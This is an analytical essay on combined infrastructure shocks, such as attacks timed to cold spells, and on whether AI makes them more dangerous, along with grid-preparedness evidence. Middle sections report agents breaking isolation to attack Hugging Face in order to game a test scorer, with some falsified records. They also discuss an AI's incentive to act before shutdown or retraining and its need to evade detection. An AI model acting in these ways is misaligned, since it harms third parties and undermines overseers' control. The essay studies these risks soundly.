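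Increasing the time horizon by the same factor is also harder at some lengths than at others. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, reanalysed results from 228 tasks and 26 models and found that tasks of two to 30 minutes differ little in difficulty for AI. Going from three minutes to 30 was therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to five hours, although both are tenfold increases.

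METR released a harder set of tasks in November, which Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) describe in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), models were still improving exponentially on some tasks but remained weaker on those that require judgement. When METR asked models to design new tests for AI, its staff found none of the designs useful, although the newest models had risen from "clearly below the bar" to "borderline above" it within a year. Planning a combined attack is more like designing a test than fixing a program, because nobody can check automatically whether a cascade would spread as intended.

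Results from everyday work are less impressive than METR's time horizons. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) estimates that its agents (AI systems that carry out tasks by themselves) completed 46% of research tasks that would take a person two to four hours, up from 23% in March. For tasks of four to eight hours, the share rose from 13% to 35%. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Naam calculates that agents reach 80% success only on tasks of about nine minutes at Google and 16 minutes at OpenAI, after correcting for ambiguous or unsolvable tasks. Naam argues that extrapolations from METR's chart overstate these lengths more than thirtyfold.

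An attacker who gets a single try needs reliability, so Naam's figures are the relevant ones. An attacker who can try again needs much less of it. Suppose a plan has ten tasks and an agent has a 46% chance of completing each one per try:

| Tries allowed at each task | Chance that all ten tasks succeed |
|---|---|
| 1 | 0.04% |
| 3 | 18% |
| 5 | 63% |

This assumes that the agent can tell when it has failed and does not keep making the same mistake. Both assumptions are more plausible for writing a program than for judging how a rival government will react. Retrying on a live target also risks alerting the defender.

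### Hundreds of agents at once

The clearest evidence of large-scale coordination among AI agents is an accident in July 2026, when a group of OpenAI's agents broke into the AI platform Hugging Face during a cybersecurity test. Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) spent six days at OpenAI investigating the incident. They report in *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* that about 1,200 agents that OpenAI had meant to keep apart had found a way to communicate. Between 8 and 13 July, the agents exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and about 700 of them joined the attack.

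The apparent motive was to pass the test. OpenAI had unintentionally given many of the agents tasks with no legitimate solution, and they were trying to find out how the automatic scorer worked so they could trick it. The agents recognised that the attack was outside their assigned work but joined anyway, partly to help the others.

The agents also divided the labour. One issued roughly a tenth of all assignments while it was active, and others passed parts of their work further down. Some gave up their own chance of passing to get information for the group. Wijk and colleagues conclude that together the agents reached milestones that a single agent of similar ability probably would not have reached. The agents went from the first message to a mass attack in less than three days, whereas the Russian operations in Ukraine that Maschmeyer studied took between three and 31 months to prepare.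 But the agents had an easier task, because they did not have to strike on a particular day or damage physical equipment.

Coordination among the agents sometimes broke down into duplicated work and conflict. Unlike a state's officers, the agents could also keep working only while someone else's computing jobs ran, and the attack faded on 12 July after many of their runs ended, including those of its main coordinators.

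The records behind these findings were so long that the investigators relied on AI agents to analyse them, and the investigators warn that these agents made errors and may have exaggerated how well coordinated the attack was. About 95% of the attackers were copies of one research model that OpenAI did not intend to release, so other models might behave differently. The investigation did not examine whether the attacking agents would have done more serious harm in other circumstances.

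Cotra, one of the investigators, argued in a personal post on Planned Obsolescence that the incident was a major warning shot and might be the last. The incident is strong evidence that large numbers of agents can organise themselves without anyone asking them to, and it suggests that a lack of staff would do little to limit future attackers. But all the work took place on computers and served one narrow goal, so it is much weaker evidence that agents could combine a cyberattack and a physical attack with a cold spell.

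### Access and secrecy

The UK government's AI Security Institute tests whether models can attack simulated company networks. In April 2026 it reported that Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview was the first model to complete all 32 steps of one such attack, which it did in three of ten attempts. The institute estimated that the attack would take a human expert about 20 hours.

That result is evidence that the model can gain access and sustain a long sequence of steps, but not that it can do so undetected, because the simulated network had no defenders and setting off alarms carried no penalty. If defenders had a 5% chance of noticing each step, the chance of all 32 steps going unnoticed would be 0.95³², or 19%, and a 30% success rate would fall to about 6%. Real networks vary widely, and some defenders notice an intruder and do nothing, as the 2015 attack on Ukraine's power companies showed.

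AI could improve secrecy by replacing people who might talk. In the earlier example, a plan that involved 200 people had an 87% chance a year of at least one leak. If AI replaced 190 of them, the chance would fall to 10%. However, the company running the AI might notice what it was doing. If the company had a 50% chance a year of noticing, the total risk would be 55%, still well below 87%. That chance would have to exceed 85% before the switch made secrecy worse.

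That danger applies to an AI system acting alone on its developer's computers, but not to a state that runs AI on its own computers. The system's copies also share a weakness that 200 people lack, because investigators who learn to recognise one copy's behaviour can then search for all the others.

The Hugging Face agents left a record that included written reasoning about their plans. About 7% of the records examined contained falsified entries, but these were small, obvious tests. Greenblatt (2026), summarizing the investigation, notes that the agents rarely seemed motivated to deceive humans and mainly aimed to fool the scorer. It is therefore still unclear how well similar agents could hide from people if they tried, and the answer matters more for an AI acting alone than for a state.

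### Predicting events and opponents

AI systems have become good at forecasting public events. One built by the British company Mantic came eighth among several hundred entrants in the summer 2025 Metaculus Cup, a tournament for predicting events such as election results and conflicts. In October 2025 the Forecasting Research Institute's ForecastBench test, which compares language models with people, still showed *superforecasters* (people with an exceptional record of accuracy) ahead of the best model. But the institute projected that models would catch up around the end of 2026.

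Tournament questions have clear answers and mostly concern events that journalists cover. Skill at answering them adds little for an attacker who wants to exploit a cold spell, because weather services already publish forecasts. It is harder to predict how damage will spread through a power grid whose details are confidential. Even perfect knowledge of the damage might not be enough to predict the outcome, since the coupled networks that Buldyrev and colleagues simulated could either collapse or survive near the threshold.

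Better forecasting would still help an attacker choose when to strike. Suppose an attack would set off a cascade on 10% of days, and without a forecast the attacker can only guess which. If a forecaster could identify days on which the chance is 30%, waiting for one of them would triple the attacker's chance of success, though the attack would still fail to set off a cascade 70% of the time.

Attackers also have to predict people. In *Escalation Risks from Language Models in Military and Diplomatic Decision-Making* (2024), Juan-Pablo Rivera and colleagues had five language models play the governments of eight fictional countries. All five models escalated in ways that were hard to predict, and in rare cases they used nuclear weapons. In 2026 Kenneth Payne of King's College London set three newer models against one another in 21 simulated nuclear crises. At least one side used a tactical nuclear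 weapon in about 95% of the games. One model was restrained in games without a deadline but escalated sharply in games with one.

These studies test how models behave when they make the decisions, so they tell us more about the danger of delegating decisions to AI than about its skill at combining shocks. The models may also have responded as if the crises were games in which nobody would die. If models do wrongly predict when a rival will back down, a state that relied on them could start a war it did not want, which would count against the idea that AI makes a state better at controlling the effects of an attack.

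### Patience and physical reach

An AI system can lose everything if its developer retrains it or shuts it down, so it may have reason not to wait, even though it has no elections to win or career to protect. In Axelrod and Iliev's model, this risk lowers persistence, the chance that an unused capability survives.

In the earlier example of an attack that does more harm in the cold, waiting for a cold spell is better only if persistence is above about 84% a month, which corresponds to an average life of about six months. Cotra notes that Claude Opus 4.6 came out only two and a half months after its predecessor. Developers often keep older models running after releasing new ones, but an AI system that expected to lose its access soon would have reason to act early rather than wait for cold weather. A system that had copied itself beyond its developer's control would risk less by waiting.

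States have much greater physical reach than AI systems. They can fire missiles, send saboteurs and move troops, which an AI system cannot do from a computer. It can direct machines already connected to a network, or pay people who do not know whom they are working for, but each person it recruits can refuse, make a mistake or call the police.

Physical work also limits how much AI can speed up a state's preparations. If AI makes a share *f* of the work *s* times faster and leaves the rest unchanged, preparation as a whole becomes faster by a factor of

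1 / [(1 − *f*) + *f*/*s*]

Suppose that planning and computer work make up 40% of the preparation for a combined attack, and that AI makes this part ten times faster. Preparation as a whole would be only about 1.6 times as fast, taking roughly 13 months instead of 20. Even if planning and computer work took no time, the other 12 months would remain. If computer work made up 90% of the preparation, the same AI would make the whole more than five times as fast. AI is therefore likely to change purely digital attacks first.

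### RAND's study of extinction

In May 2025 the research organisation RAND published *On the Extinction Risk from Artificial Intelligence*, which examined whether AI could kill everyone through nuclear war, engineered pathogens or malicious geoengineering that heats the planet. RAND found that creating an extinction threat by any of these routes would be immensely challenging, but could not rule it out.

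RAND concluded that to cause human extinction, an AI system would need to have that aim, control key physical systems, be able to keep running without human maintenance, and be able to deceive or persuade people so that it could get help and avoid discovery. The Sociable's *RAND wargames to see if AI could wipe out humanity* (2025) adds that AI could still cause considerable devastation if someone gave it a destructive aim, access to critical systems and the power to make decisions.

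Michael Vermeer, a physical scientist who co-wrote the study, explained its findings in Scientific American's *Could AI Really Kill Off Humans?*, where he said pandemics and nuclear war seemed more tangible dangers to him than AI. ConsumerAffairs' *RAND Scientist* reports that he thinks nuclear war and climate change are unlikely to cause extinction and that pandemics are a greater threat. Extinction is difficult partly because people are numerous and spread out. A disaster that killed 99.99% of them would leave about 800,000 alive.

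The Existential Risk Observatory, a non-profit that campaigns on such dangers, replied in *Yes RAND, AI Could Really Cause Human Extinction*. One argument in that exchange is that an AI system that had already taken control of society would not need to kill everyone at once. It could get people to do much of the killing and take as long as it needed to finish.

This criticism is fair if RAND's scenarios assume that humans can still resist, and it would make survivors in remote places a much smaller obstacle. But the difficulty would then come earlier, because the AI would first have to take control while governments, armies and rival AI systems could still stop it. It might do that through a combined attack, so how well it could coordinate one matters more than how the last survivors would die.

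Studying the three routes separately could also understate the danger. Suppose that each of two disasters would spare 1% of the world's 8.2 billion people, or 82 million. The number who survive both depends on who they are:

- If surviving one has no bearing on surviving the other, about 820,000 people remain.
- If the same remote communities survive both, 82 million remain.
- If the survivors of one disaster depend on something that the other destroys, there may be none.

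Measured in deaths, the interaction effect is strongly negative in all three cases, because a second disaster cannot kill people who died in the first. But extinction depends on the number of survivors, which a second disaster can greatly reduce even when it adds few deaths. Each additional route also gives the plan another way to fail, so a combination could be both deadlier and less likely to succeed than a single attack. Without estimates of both deadliness and the chance of success, it is unclear whether RAND's conclusion is too reassuring.

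The RAND study is even less reassuring about a global catastrophe. A disaster that killed 10% of humanity would kill about 820 million people and leave more than seven billion alive. An AI-assisted attack could kill that many while falling far short of what RAND considered necessary for extinction.

### Which attacker is the most dangerous

For now, a state using advanced AI looks more capable than a state without it or an AI acting alone. It keeps its soldiers, spies and secret intelligence, and AI lets it do far more planning and computer work. The advantage over a large state without AI may be modest, since such a state already employs thousands of trained people and still finds cascades hard to predict. A small state could gain more, because a lack of skilled staff is more likely to limit it. Defenders can use the same AI systems, so faster attacks would not necessarily succeed more often.

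Today, an AI system acting alone would probably coordinate shocks less well than a capable state. It could organise more workers within hours, but it has little physical reach and depends on computers that other people can switch off. This would no longer hold if it gained lasting control over a state's forces or a large part of the state's industry.

The judgement could quickly become outdated even without such a change. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) examined the company's internal data. According to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026), METR estimated that Anthropic's models were improving about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025 (plausible range 1.3 to three times), and attributed around 80% of the acceleration to AI itself. Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative,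 so outsiders cannot check the estimate.

A working year is about 2,000 hours, which is 7.4 doublings from Claude Opus 4.6's 12-hour horizon. If each doubling takes 131 days, a model would reach a one-year horizon in roughly late 2028. Doubling the pace would bring that forward to mid-2027. Fithian's analysis gives reason to doubt that later doublings will be as easy as earlier ones, and Naam's gives reason to doubt that a one-year horizon would carry over to real work.

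Several kinds of evidence would make an AI system acting alone look more dangerous:

- It completes simulated attacks against skilled defenders who are actively looking for it.
- It keeps a harmful plan hidden from its developers for months.
- It predicts how failures will spread in real infrastructure better than the engineers who run it.
- It obtains physical work from people or machines over a long period without anyone noticing its purpose.

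The third of these would also raise the estimate for a state using AI, because poor prediction is the limit that extra staff cannot remove. The case for treating AI as more than extra staff would be much weaker if agents' success on real work stopped rising, or if defenders regularly caught the agents within the first few steps.

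## How to prepare for combined shocks

A defender can make a combined attack less harmful without knowing who will launch it. Reserves reduce overload, while separating systems and keeping manual controls limits cascades. Shortening vulnerable periods gives an attacker fewer good opportunities, and sharing records makes attacks harder to disguise. All of these measures cost money every year, including years without a crisis.

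### Reserves against overload

The case for buying a reserve depends on how the buyer estimates the chance of two shocks coinciding. Suppose a spare generator costs 1 unit a year and prevents 100 units of harm whenever an attack falls in a vulnerable period. In the earlier timing example, random attacks did so in about 0.08% of years, so the generator would save 0.08 units a year and look like a waste. If attackers always wait for a vulnerable period, the chance rises to as much as 2% a year and the generator saves up to 2 units a year.

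Reserves fail when several owners count on the same reserve, or when the rules for releasing it don't fit the event. Since 2006, many US utilities have shared spare transformers through the Spare Transformer Equipment Program. A member must sell a spare to an affected member, but only after a terrorist attack that leads the president to declare an emergency. An attack that was mistaken for an accident would not trigger the obligation, though members could still help voluntarily.

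Stocks also run down. The US government issued about 85 million N95 masks from its national stockpile during the 2009 flu pandemic and had not replaced most of them when COVID-19 arrived.

### Separation and manual control against cascades

Cutting the links between systems stops failures from spreading, but it also prevents one system from supplying another during a shortage. Suppose two regions can each generate 110 units of electricity and each normally need 100. On 20 days a year, heat raises one region's demand to 118. If the regions are linked, their combined capacity of 220 units covers their combined demand of 218 on those days. If they are separate, the hot region is 8 units short on each of those days, a total of 160 unit-days a year.

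The link also lets a failure in one region black out the other. If that happens once in ten years and lasts ten days, the second region loses an average of 100 unit-days a year. Permanent separation would therefore do more harm than good in this case. A link that disconnects only when a failure starts to spread would avoid most of both losses if it worked, but barriers can fail, as Microsoft's did in November 2026. Links can also help restart a grid after a collapse, as Spain's connections with France and Morocco did after the blackout of April 2025.

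Manual control limited the outages from the 2015 attack on Ukraine's power companies to a few hours. It requires people who know the equipment and can reach it, so a utility has to pay for training and for more staff than automation needs. Manual control can fail if snow or flooding keeps crews away from substations, and a patient attacker would wait for those conditions.

### Fewer good moments to attack

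Utilities can schedule maintenance outside the cold months, hospitals can restock quickly after an emergency, and companies can keep security staff on duty at weekends. These measures reduce the number of vulnerable days, but they require overtime pay and cause some inconvenience. They do little against attackers who are certain to keep their access, because those attackers can wait for one of the vulnerable days that remain.

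Most attackers lack that certainty. In the earlier example based on Axelrod and Iliev's model, an attacker with a durable single-use capability did better by waiting when 20% of months had a cold spell. If only 10% of months are vulnerable, waiting is worth 11.3 and attacking at the first chance is worth 11.6. The attacker then does better to strike at once, most likely in mild weather when the defender can cope. Finding and removing intruders also makes waiting less attractive, so this and reducing the number of vulnerable months reinforce each other.

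### Shared records against concealment

Suppose that 20 utilities each have one puzzling equipment failure a year, at random. If three of these failures happened in the same week, no single utility would notice anything odd, but someone with all the records would. They would know that chance alone produces such a week about once every three years, which is rare enough to justify a closer look.

Reporting takes staff time and exposes companies to the risk of lawsuits or bad publicity. The United States partly solved this problem in aviation in 1976, when it began letting pilots report safety problems confidentially, with some protection from penalties. A 2022 US law will require infrastructure companies to report serious cyberattacks within 72 hours, but CISA missed the October 2025 deadline for the final rule. Reporting can also fail if analysts receive more trivial reports than they can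 read. Better records may help establish who was responsible for an attack, although better detection does not always strengthen deterrence.

### Storms do not choose their targets

*Nature plays with dice* (Golany, Kaplan and colleagues, 2009) compares how a defender with a limited budget should protect sites against chance events and against an adversary. It assumes that each unit of spending on a site reduces the damage there by a fixed amount. Under that assumption, a defender facing chance events should concentrate on the sites where spending has the most effect, while one facing an adversary should spread the money to reduce the damage at whichever site would suffer most.

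An invented example with two sites shows how preparing for a storm differs from preparing for an attacker. Site A would lose 100 if hit while undefended, and each unit of spending reduces that loss by 6. Site B would lose 80, and each unit reduces that loss by 4. The defender has ten units to spend. A storm has a 10% chance a year of hitting each site, while an attacker hits the site that would lose more.

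| Spending | Loss at A if hit | Loss at B if hit | Expected yearly loss from storms | Loss from one attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 100 | 80 | 18 | 100 |
| All ten units on A | 40 | 80 | 12 | 80 |
| Six on A, four on B | 64 | 64 | 12.8 | 64 |
| In proportion to the original losses | 67 | 62 | 12.9 | 67 |

Spending everything on A is the best protection against storms, but an attacker would then choose B. With the six-four split, neither site is a better target than the other. Golany and colleagues describe it as common practice to divide the money in proportion to what each site could lose, but that is not the best protection against either storms or an attacker.

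The six-four split adds 0.8 a year to storm damage but reduces the damage from an attack by 16, so it is the better plan if the chance of an attack is above 5% a year. A defender who thinks attacks are rarer should protect mainly against the weather, even though this leaves an obvious weak point.

Attackers can also change how hard they try. Zhuang and Bier (2007), in *Balancing Terrorism and Natural Disasters*, model an attacker who weighs the value of damaging a target against the effort required. In their main example, the probability that an attack succeeds is

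*P* = *a* / [10(*a* + *d* + *c*)]

where *a* is the attacker's effort, *d* is the defender's spending and *c* is the security the site already has. With *c* at 1 and each unit of effort costing the attacker 1, the formula gives three kinds of attacker:

| Value of the damage to the attacker | Effort if there is no defence | Effect of more defence | Defence that stops the attack |
|---|---|---|---|
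| 5 | 0 | None, since there is no attack | 0 |
| 25 | 0.6 | Effort falls at once | 1.5 |
| 500 | 6.1 | Effort rises to 12.5, then falls | 49 |

Without defence, the most determined attacker has an 8.6% chance of success. If the defender spends 11.5 units, the attacker doubles its effort and the chance falls to 5%. It would have fallen to 3.3% if the attacker's effort had stayed the same, so a planner who ignored the attacker's reaction would overestimate how much the defence helps.

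Zhuang and Bier also find that defenders generally do better to announce their defences than to hide them, because attackers can be deterred only by defences they know about. This is sound advice if the defender has planned for the attacker's response. In the two-site example, announcing the six-four split would not help the attacker choose a target, but announcing that all the money went to A would reveal that B is undefended.

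An important limit of the model for combined shocks is that it assumes attacks and natural disasters strike independently and counts a site damaged by both only once. In the model, the combined damage at a single site therefore never exceeds the sum of the damage from each alone, and the attacker cannot gain by waiting for a storm. Zhuang and Bier offer the model for qualitative insight and do not expect it to be used to set budgets.

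### When to protect against all hazards

Some measures work only against storms, some only against attackers, and some against both. *Defending against terrorism, natural disaster, and all hazards* (Hausken, Bier and Zhuang, 2009) includes all three kinds of measure in one model, with a terrorist who decides how hard to attack.

The basic comparison is simple. Let *S* be the expected yearly loss from storms and *T* the expected yearly loss from attacks. A flood wall removes a share *s* of the storm losses. For the same price, a stock of spare parts removes a smaller share *r* of both. The spare parts are the better purchase when

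*r*(*S* + *T*) > *sS*

If *S* is 10, *s* is 50% and *r* is 40%, the wall saves 5 units a year. The spare parts save 4.8 if *T* is 2 and 5.2 if *T* is 3. All-hazards protection is therefore better value when the threats are of similar size, or when it works nearly as well as specialised protection. If one threat dominates, specialised protection is usually better value.

An attacker's ability to switch targets strengthens the case for all-hazards protection. Guards at one site may only send the attacker to another, whereas spare parts that fit both sites are useful whichever one is attacked. Spare parts also help when a storm and an attack coincide. However, Zhuang and Bier point out that the all-hazards approach tends to emphasise emergency response over prevention and does not explicitly account for how terrorists will react. A single depot full of spares could become the most attractive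 target.

### The winter of 2025–26

The best recent evidence that preparation works comes from the North American power grid. After a cold spell caused blackouts in 2021, regulators introduced mandatory rules on protecting power plants from freezing. Winter Storm Fern and the cold that followed it tested these protections between 23 January and 10 February 2026.

The table gives *unplanned outages*, the generating capacity that was unexpectedly unavailable at the worst moment, and *load shedding*, the demand that operators cut off to save the rest of the grid. The figures in the first three rows come from Power Magazine's *Five Winters After Uri*.

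| Event | Peak unplanned outages | Load shedding |
|---|---|---|
| Winter Storm Uri, February 2021 | 61,305 MW | 23,418 MW |
| Winter Storm Elliott, December 2022 | 90,500 MW | 5,400 MW |
| Four storms, January 2025 | 71,022 MW | None |
| Fern and Gianna, early 2026 | Comparable to January 2025 | None |

The final row is based on a joint review by the Federal Energy Regulatory Commission (FERC) and the North American Electric Reliability Corporation (NERC), which sets grid standards. Howland (2026), in *Unplanned power plant outages fell sharply during 2025/26 winter storms*, credits better preparation and power transfers between regions with avoiding planned blackouts. But FERC describes the outages as comparable in size to those of January 2025, so the improvement is relative to storms before then.

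The storms struck different areas, so regional figures are better evidence than national totals, which are hard to compare. In Texas, outages at power stations other than wind and solar peaked above 30,000 MW during Uri and stayed between about 8,000 and 10,000 MW in three later storms, according to Power Magazine. By October 2025 the Texas grid operator, ERCOT, had done 4,079 inspections under the state's winter rules. The grid operator for much of the Midwest lost about 21,000 MW in both Uri and Elliott but only about 9,000 MW in January 2025.

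ERCOT's *Winter Storm Fern* (2026) reports no systemwide outages, no emergency alert and no appeal to save power. Factors other than preparation contributed to this. ERCOT (2026) later estimated that large customers, mainly oil and gas operations and cryptocurrency miners, had cut demand by about 9,000 MW, roughly a tenth of what the peak would otherwise have been. Elsewhere, the storm was less cold than forecast, schools and businesses closed, and the US energy secretary issued emergency orders that made more generation available. The national figures do not separate the effects of these causes, but comparing weatherproofed and unprotected plants in the same cold would.

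NERC's chief executive, James Robb, told Congress that Fern had been a near miss, according to Power Magazine. Operators declared 26 energy emergencies, two of them at the level just below load shedding. Outages in the mid-Atlantic region averaged 18,000 to 19,000 MW, above the expected 15,900 MW, according to figures from the regional operator, PJM, reported by RTO Insider. Gas plants there delivered only 82% of their rated contribution at the peak, according to the consultancy Grid Strategies.

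Fuel was a greater worry than the number of power stations. ISO New England's *Winter 2025/2026 recap* (2026) gives a peak demand of 20,182 MW and total consumption of 7,669 gigawatt-hours over the 19 days. Average demand was therefore about 83% of the peak, which left little chance to recover between peaks. RTO Insider reports that plants burned about half of the region's stored oil. A second spell of the same length soon after could have used up the rest unless deliveries kept pace. NYISO, New York's grid operator, also warns that long cold spells raise demand while restricting fuel supply.

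Reserves have limits too. Power Magazine describes a plant in Georgia that added enough oil storage to run at full power for about 70 hours, which would cover 15% of a 19-day cold spell. Utility Dive reports that batteries in Texas supplied 3,800 MW at peak times in January 2025, but batteries need recharging.

The standards rely on past weather. Each plant must plan for a temperature so low that only 0.2% of winter hours since 2000 have been colder, or about four hours in an average winter. During Winter Storm Elliott, Knoxville spent about 25 hours below its threshold. Owners also have up to four years to install new freeze protection. Robb (2026) warned in *Testimony of James B. Robb* that electricity demand is growing faster than supply. FERC's remaining recommendations are to build more gas infrastructure, improve coordination between gas and electricity companies, and forecast demand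 better.

The winter record is good evidence that plants can be made to work in freezing weather, and that they then leave more spare capacity for an attacker to overcome. But an attacker, unlike the cold, can look for whatever the new rules left unprotected, and the record is not evidence that plants would withstand that.

### Exercises that combine shocks

Exercises can test combinations of shocks that have not happened yet. Every two years since 2011, NERC has run GridEx, in which utilities and officials respond to simulated cyber and physical attacks on the grid. After the 2015 exercise and that year's attack in Ukraine, the US electricity industry set up a mutual assistance scheme through which utilities lend one another cybersecurity staff. This adds to response capacity, though in a nationwide attack every utility might need its own staff at once.

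In November 2018, the US defence research agency DARPA and the Department of Energy held an exercise on Plum Island, New York, in which engineers had to restart a section of grid from a complete blackout while a team of testers attacked its computers. In Cyber Yankee, an annual exercise in New England, National Guard units practise helping utilities respond to cyberattacks. The Guard also fills sandbags and clears roads after storms, and many of its cyber specialists have civilian jobs in the same field. Planners preparing for a storm combined with a cyberattack could therefore count the same people three times, for storm relief, cyber response and their civilian jobs.

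Germany's 2004 national crisis exercise, LÜKEX, combined severe winter weather, long power cuts and terrorist attacks, almost exactly the combination that Berlin later faced. The exercise led to a handbook on managing power failures, which the state of Baden-Württemberg and the federal civil protection office published in 2010. Yet after the Berlin fire of January 2026, the expert commission still found the city unprepared for anything larger.

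The European Union's 2024 Cyber Europe exercise tested how national agencies would cooperate during attacks on energy systems, and in 2023 the United Kingdom rehearsed a nationwide power failure in Exercise Mighty Oak. Neither exercise will change much unless someone acts on its findings. Exercise Cygnus, a British flu pandemic exercise in 2016, produced 22 recommendations, but the National Audit Office reported that the government had completed only eight by June 2020. Officials had paused some of the work because preparing for another possible shock, leaving the EU without a deal, had used up the capacity for it.

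### Plans and what followed them

In December 2018 the President's National Infrastructure Advisory Council, a panel of senior figures from industry and government, published *Surviving a Catastrophic Power Outage*. The report considered an outage, possibly made worse by a cyberattack, that lasts weeks or months, affects tens of millions of people and requires more help than neighbours can send. It concluded that existing plans were not designed for an event of that size.

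Governments have acted on some of the council's recommendations. The council wanted gas pipelines to keep working through a months-long outage. Grid operators must now give identified gas facilities priority for power when they shed load, according to Power Magazine, but freeze protection for gas equipment is still voluntary in most of North America. The council also asked for a national standard for the outages that infrastructure should survive. The cold-weather rules set a much narrower standard, for power plants at low temperatures. The council also proposed "community enclaves", where essential services would share protected power and supplies. A 2021 law provided billions of dollars for grid projects that could support these enclaves but did not require anyone to build them.

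In March 2025, an executive order moved more responsibility for preparedness to state and local governments. These governments know local needs better, but the council had been concerned with a disaster too large for them to handle.

The EU moved towards more central coordination in the same month. Its Preparedness Union Strategy lists 30 actions, including larger stockpiles, minimum requirements for essential services, regular joint exercises and advice to households to keep supplies for 72 hours. In July 2025 the European Commission added a stockpiling strategy and proposed spending €10.7 billion on civil protection and health emergencies, starting only in 2028 and running to 2034. The EU already has some reserves and has sent generators from them to Ukraine.

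National governments may be slow to carry out the rest, as most were with an earlier EU directive on protecting critical services. Member states had until October 2024 to write that directive into national law, and the next month the European Commission opened proceedings against 24 of the 27 for not having fully done so.

The two plans also differ on how long people should be able to manage alone. The US council recommended two weeks. The EU's target is 72 hours, which would have run out before power returned to all the homes affected by the Berlin fire. A longer target is harder for poorer households to meet because they have less money and space for supplies, and a plan that relies on private stocks may leave them with nothing.

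### Defensive AI and hurried repairs

AI can help defenders find and fix software flaws before attackers use them. In DARPA's AI Cyber Challenge, which ended in August 2025, seven teams' automated systems searched widely used software into which the organisers had inserted 70 flaws. Together they found 54 and fixed 43, at an average cost of about $152 per task. They also found 18 flaws that the organisers had not planted. Repairing a power station's controls is harder, because the operator cannot restart them at will to test a fix.

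AI can also monitor networks for signs of intrusion. A tool that examines a million events a day and wrongly flags 0.01% of them still produces 100 false alarms a day. If analysts can check 120 alarms a day, a storm that triggers a few dozen more will create a backlog just when an attacker might want one. Utilities that use the same tool would also miss the same intrusions.

Faster discovery of software flaws creates pressure to install fixes quickly, and a faulty fix can do as much damage as an attack. In July 2024 a defective update from the security company CrowdStrike crashed about 8.5 million Windows computers and disrupted airlines, banks and hospitals. Faster patching may also have contributed to some of the smaller outages of November 2026.

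Whether to hurry depends on how soon attackers will exploit the flaw. Suppose that installing a fix at once has a 3% chance of causing an outage, that five days of testing reduce this to 0.5%, and that an outage and an attack do equal harm:

| Chance of attack each day before the fix | Total risk if installed at once | Total risk if tested for five days |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 3% | 5.4% |
| 0.2% | 3% | 1.5% |

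Hurrying is right only in the first case. But AI may produce many fixes at once, and each fix's small risk of causing an outage adds up. If the operator installs 100 independent fixes immediately, the chance of at least one outage is 95%. Testing them first lowers it to 39%.

Installing each fix on a few machines first limits the damage if the fix is faulty. If CrowdStrike had first tried its update on 1% of the roughly 8.5 million computers it crashed, only about 85,000 would have failed. The other 99% would have waited a little longer for protection, which is reasonable unless an attack is already under way. An operator can also update its main system and its backup on different days, so that one bad fix cannot disable both.

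Many organisations ban software changes over holidays and in peak season to avoid outages when few staff are available. The ban also leaves known flaws unfixed during those periods, when an attacker may prefer to strike. Testing and installing fixes shortly before the ban begins reduces both risks, but it cannot help with flaws discovered after that.
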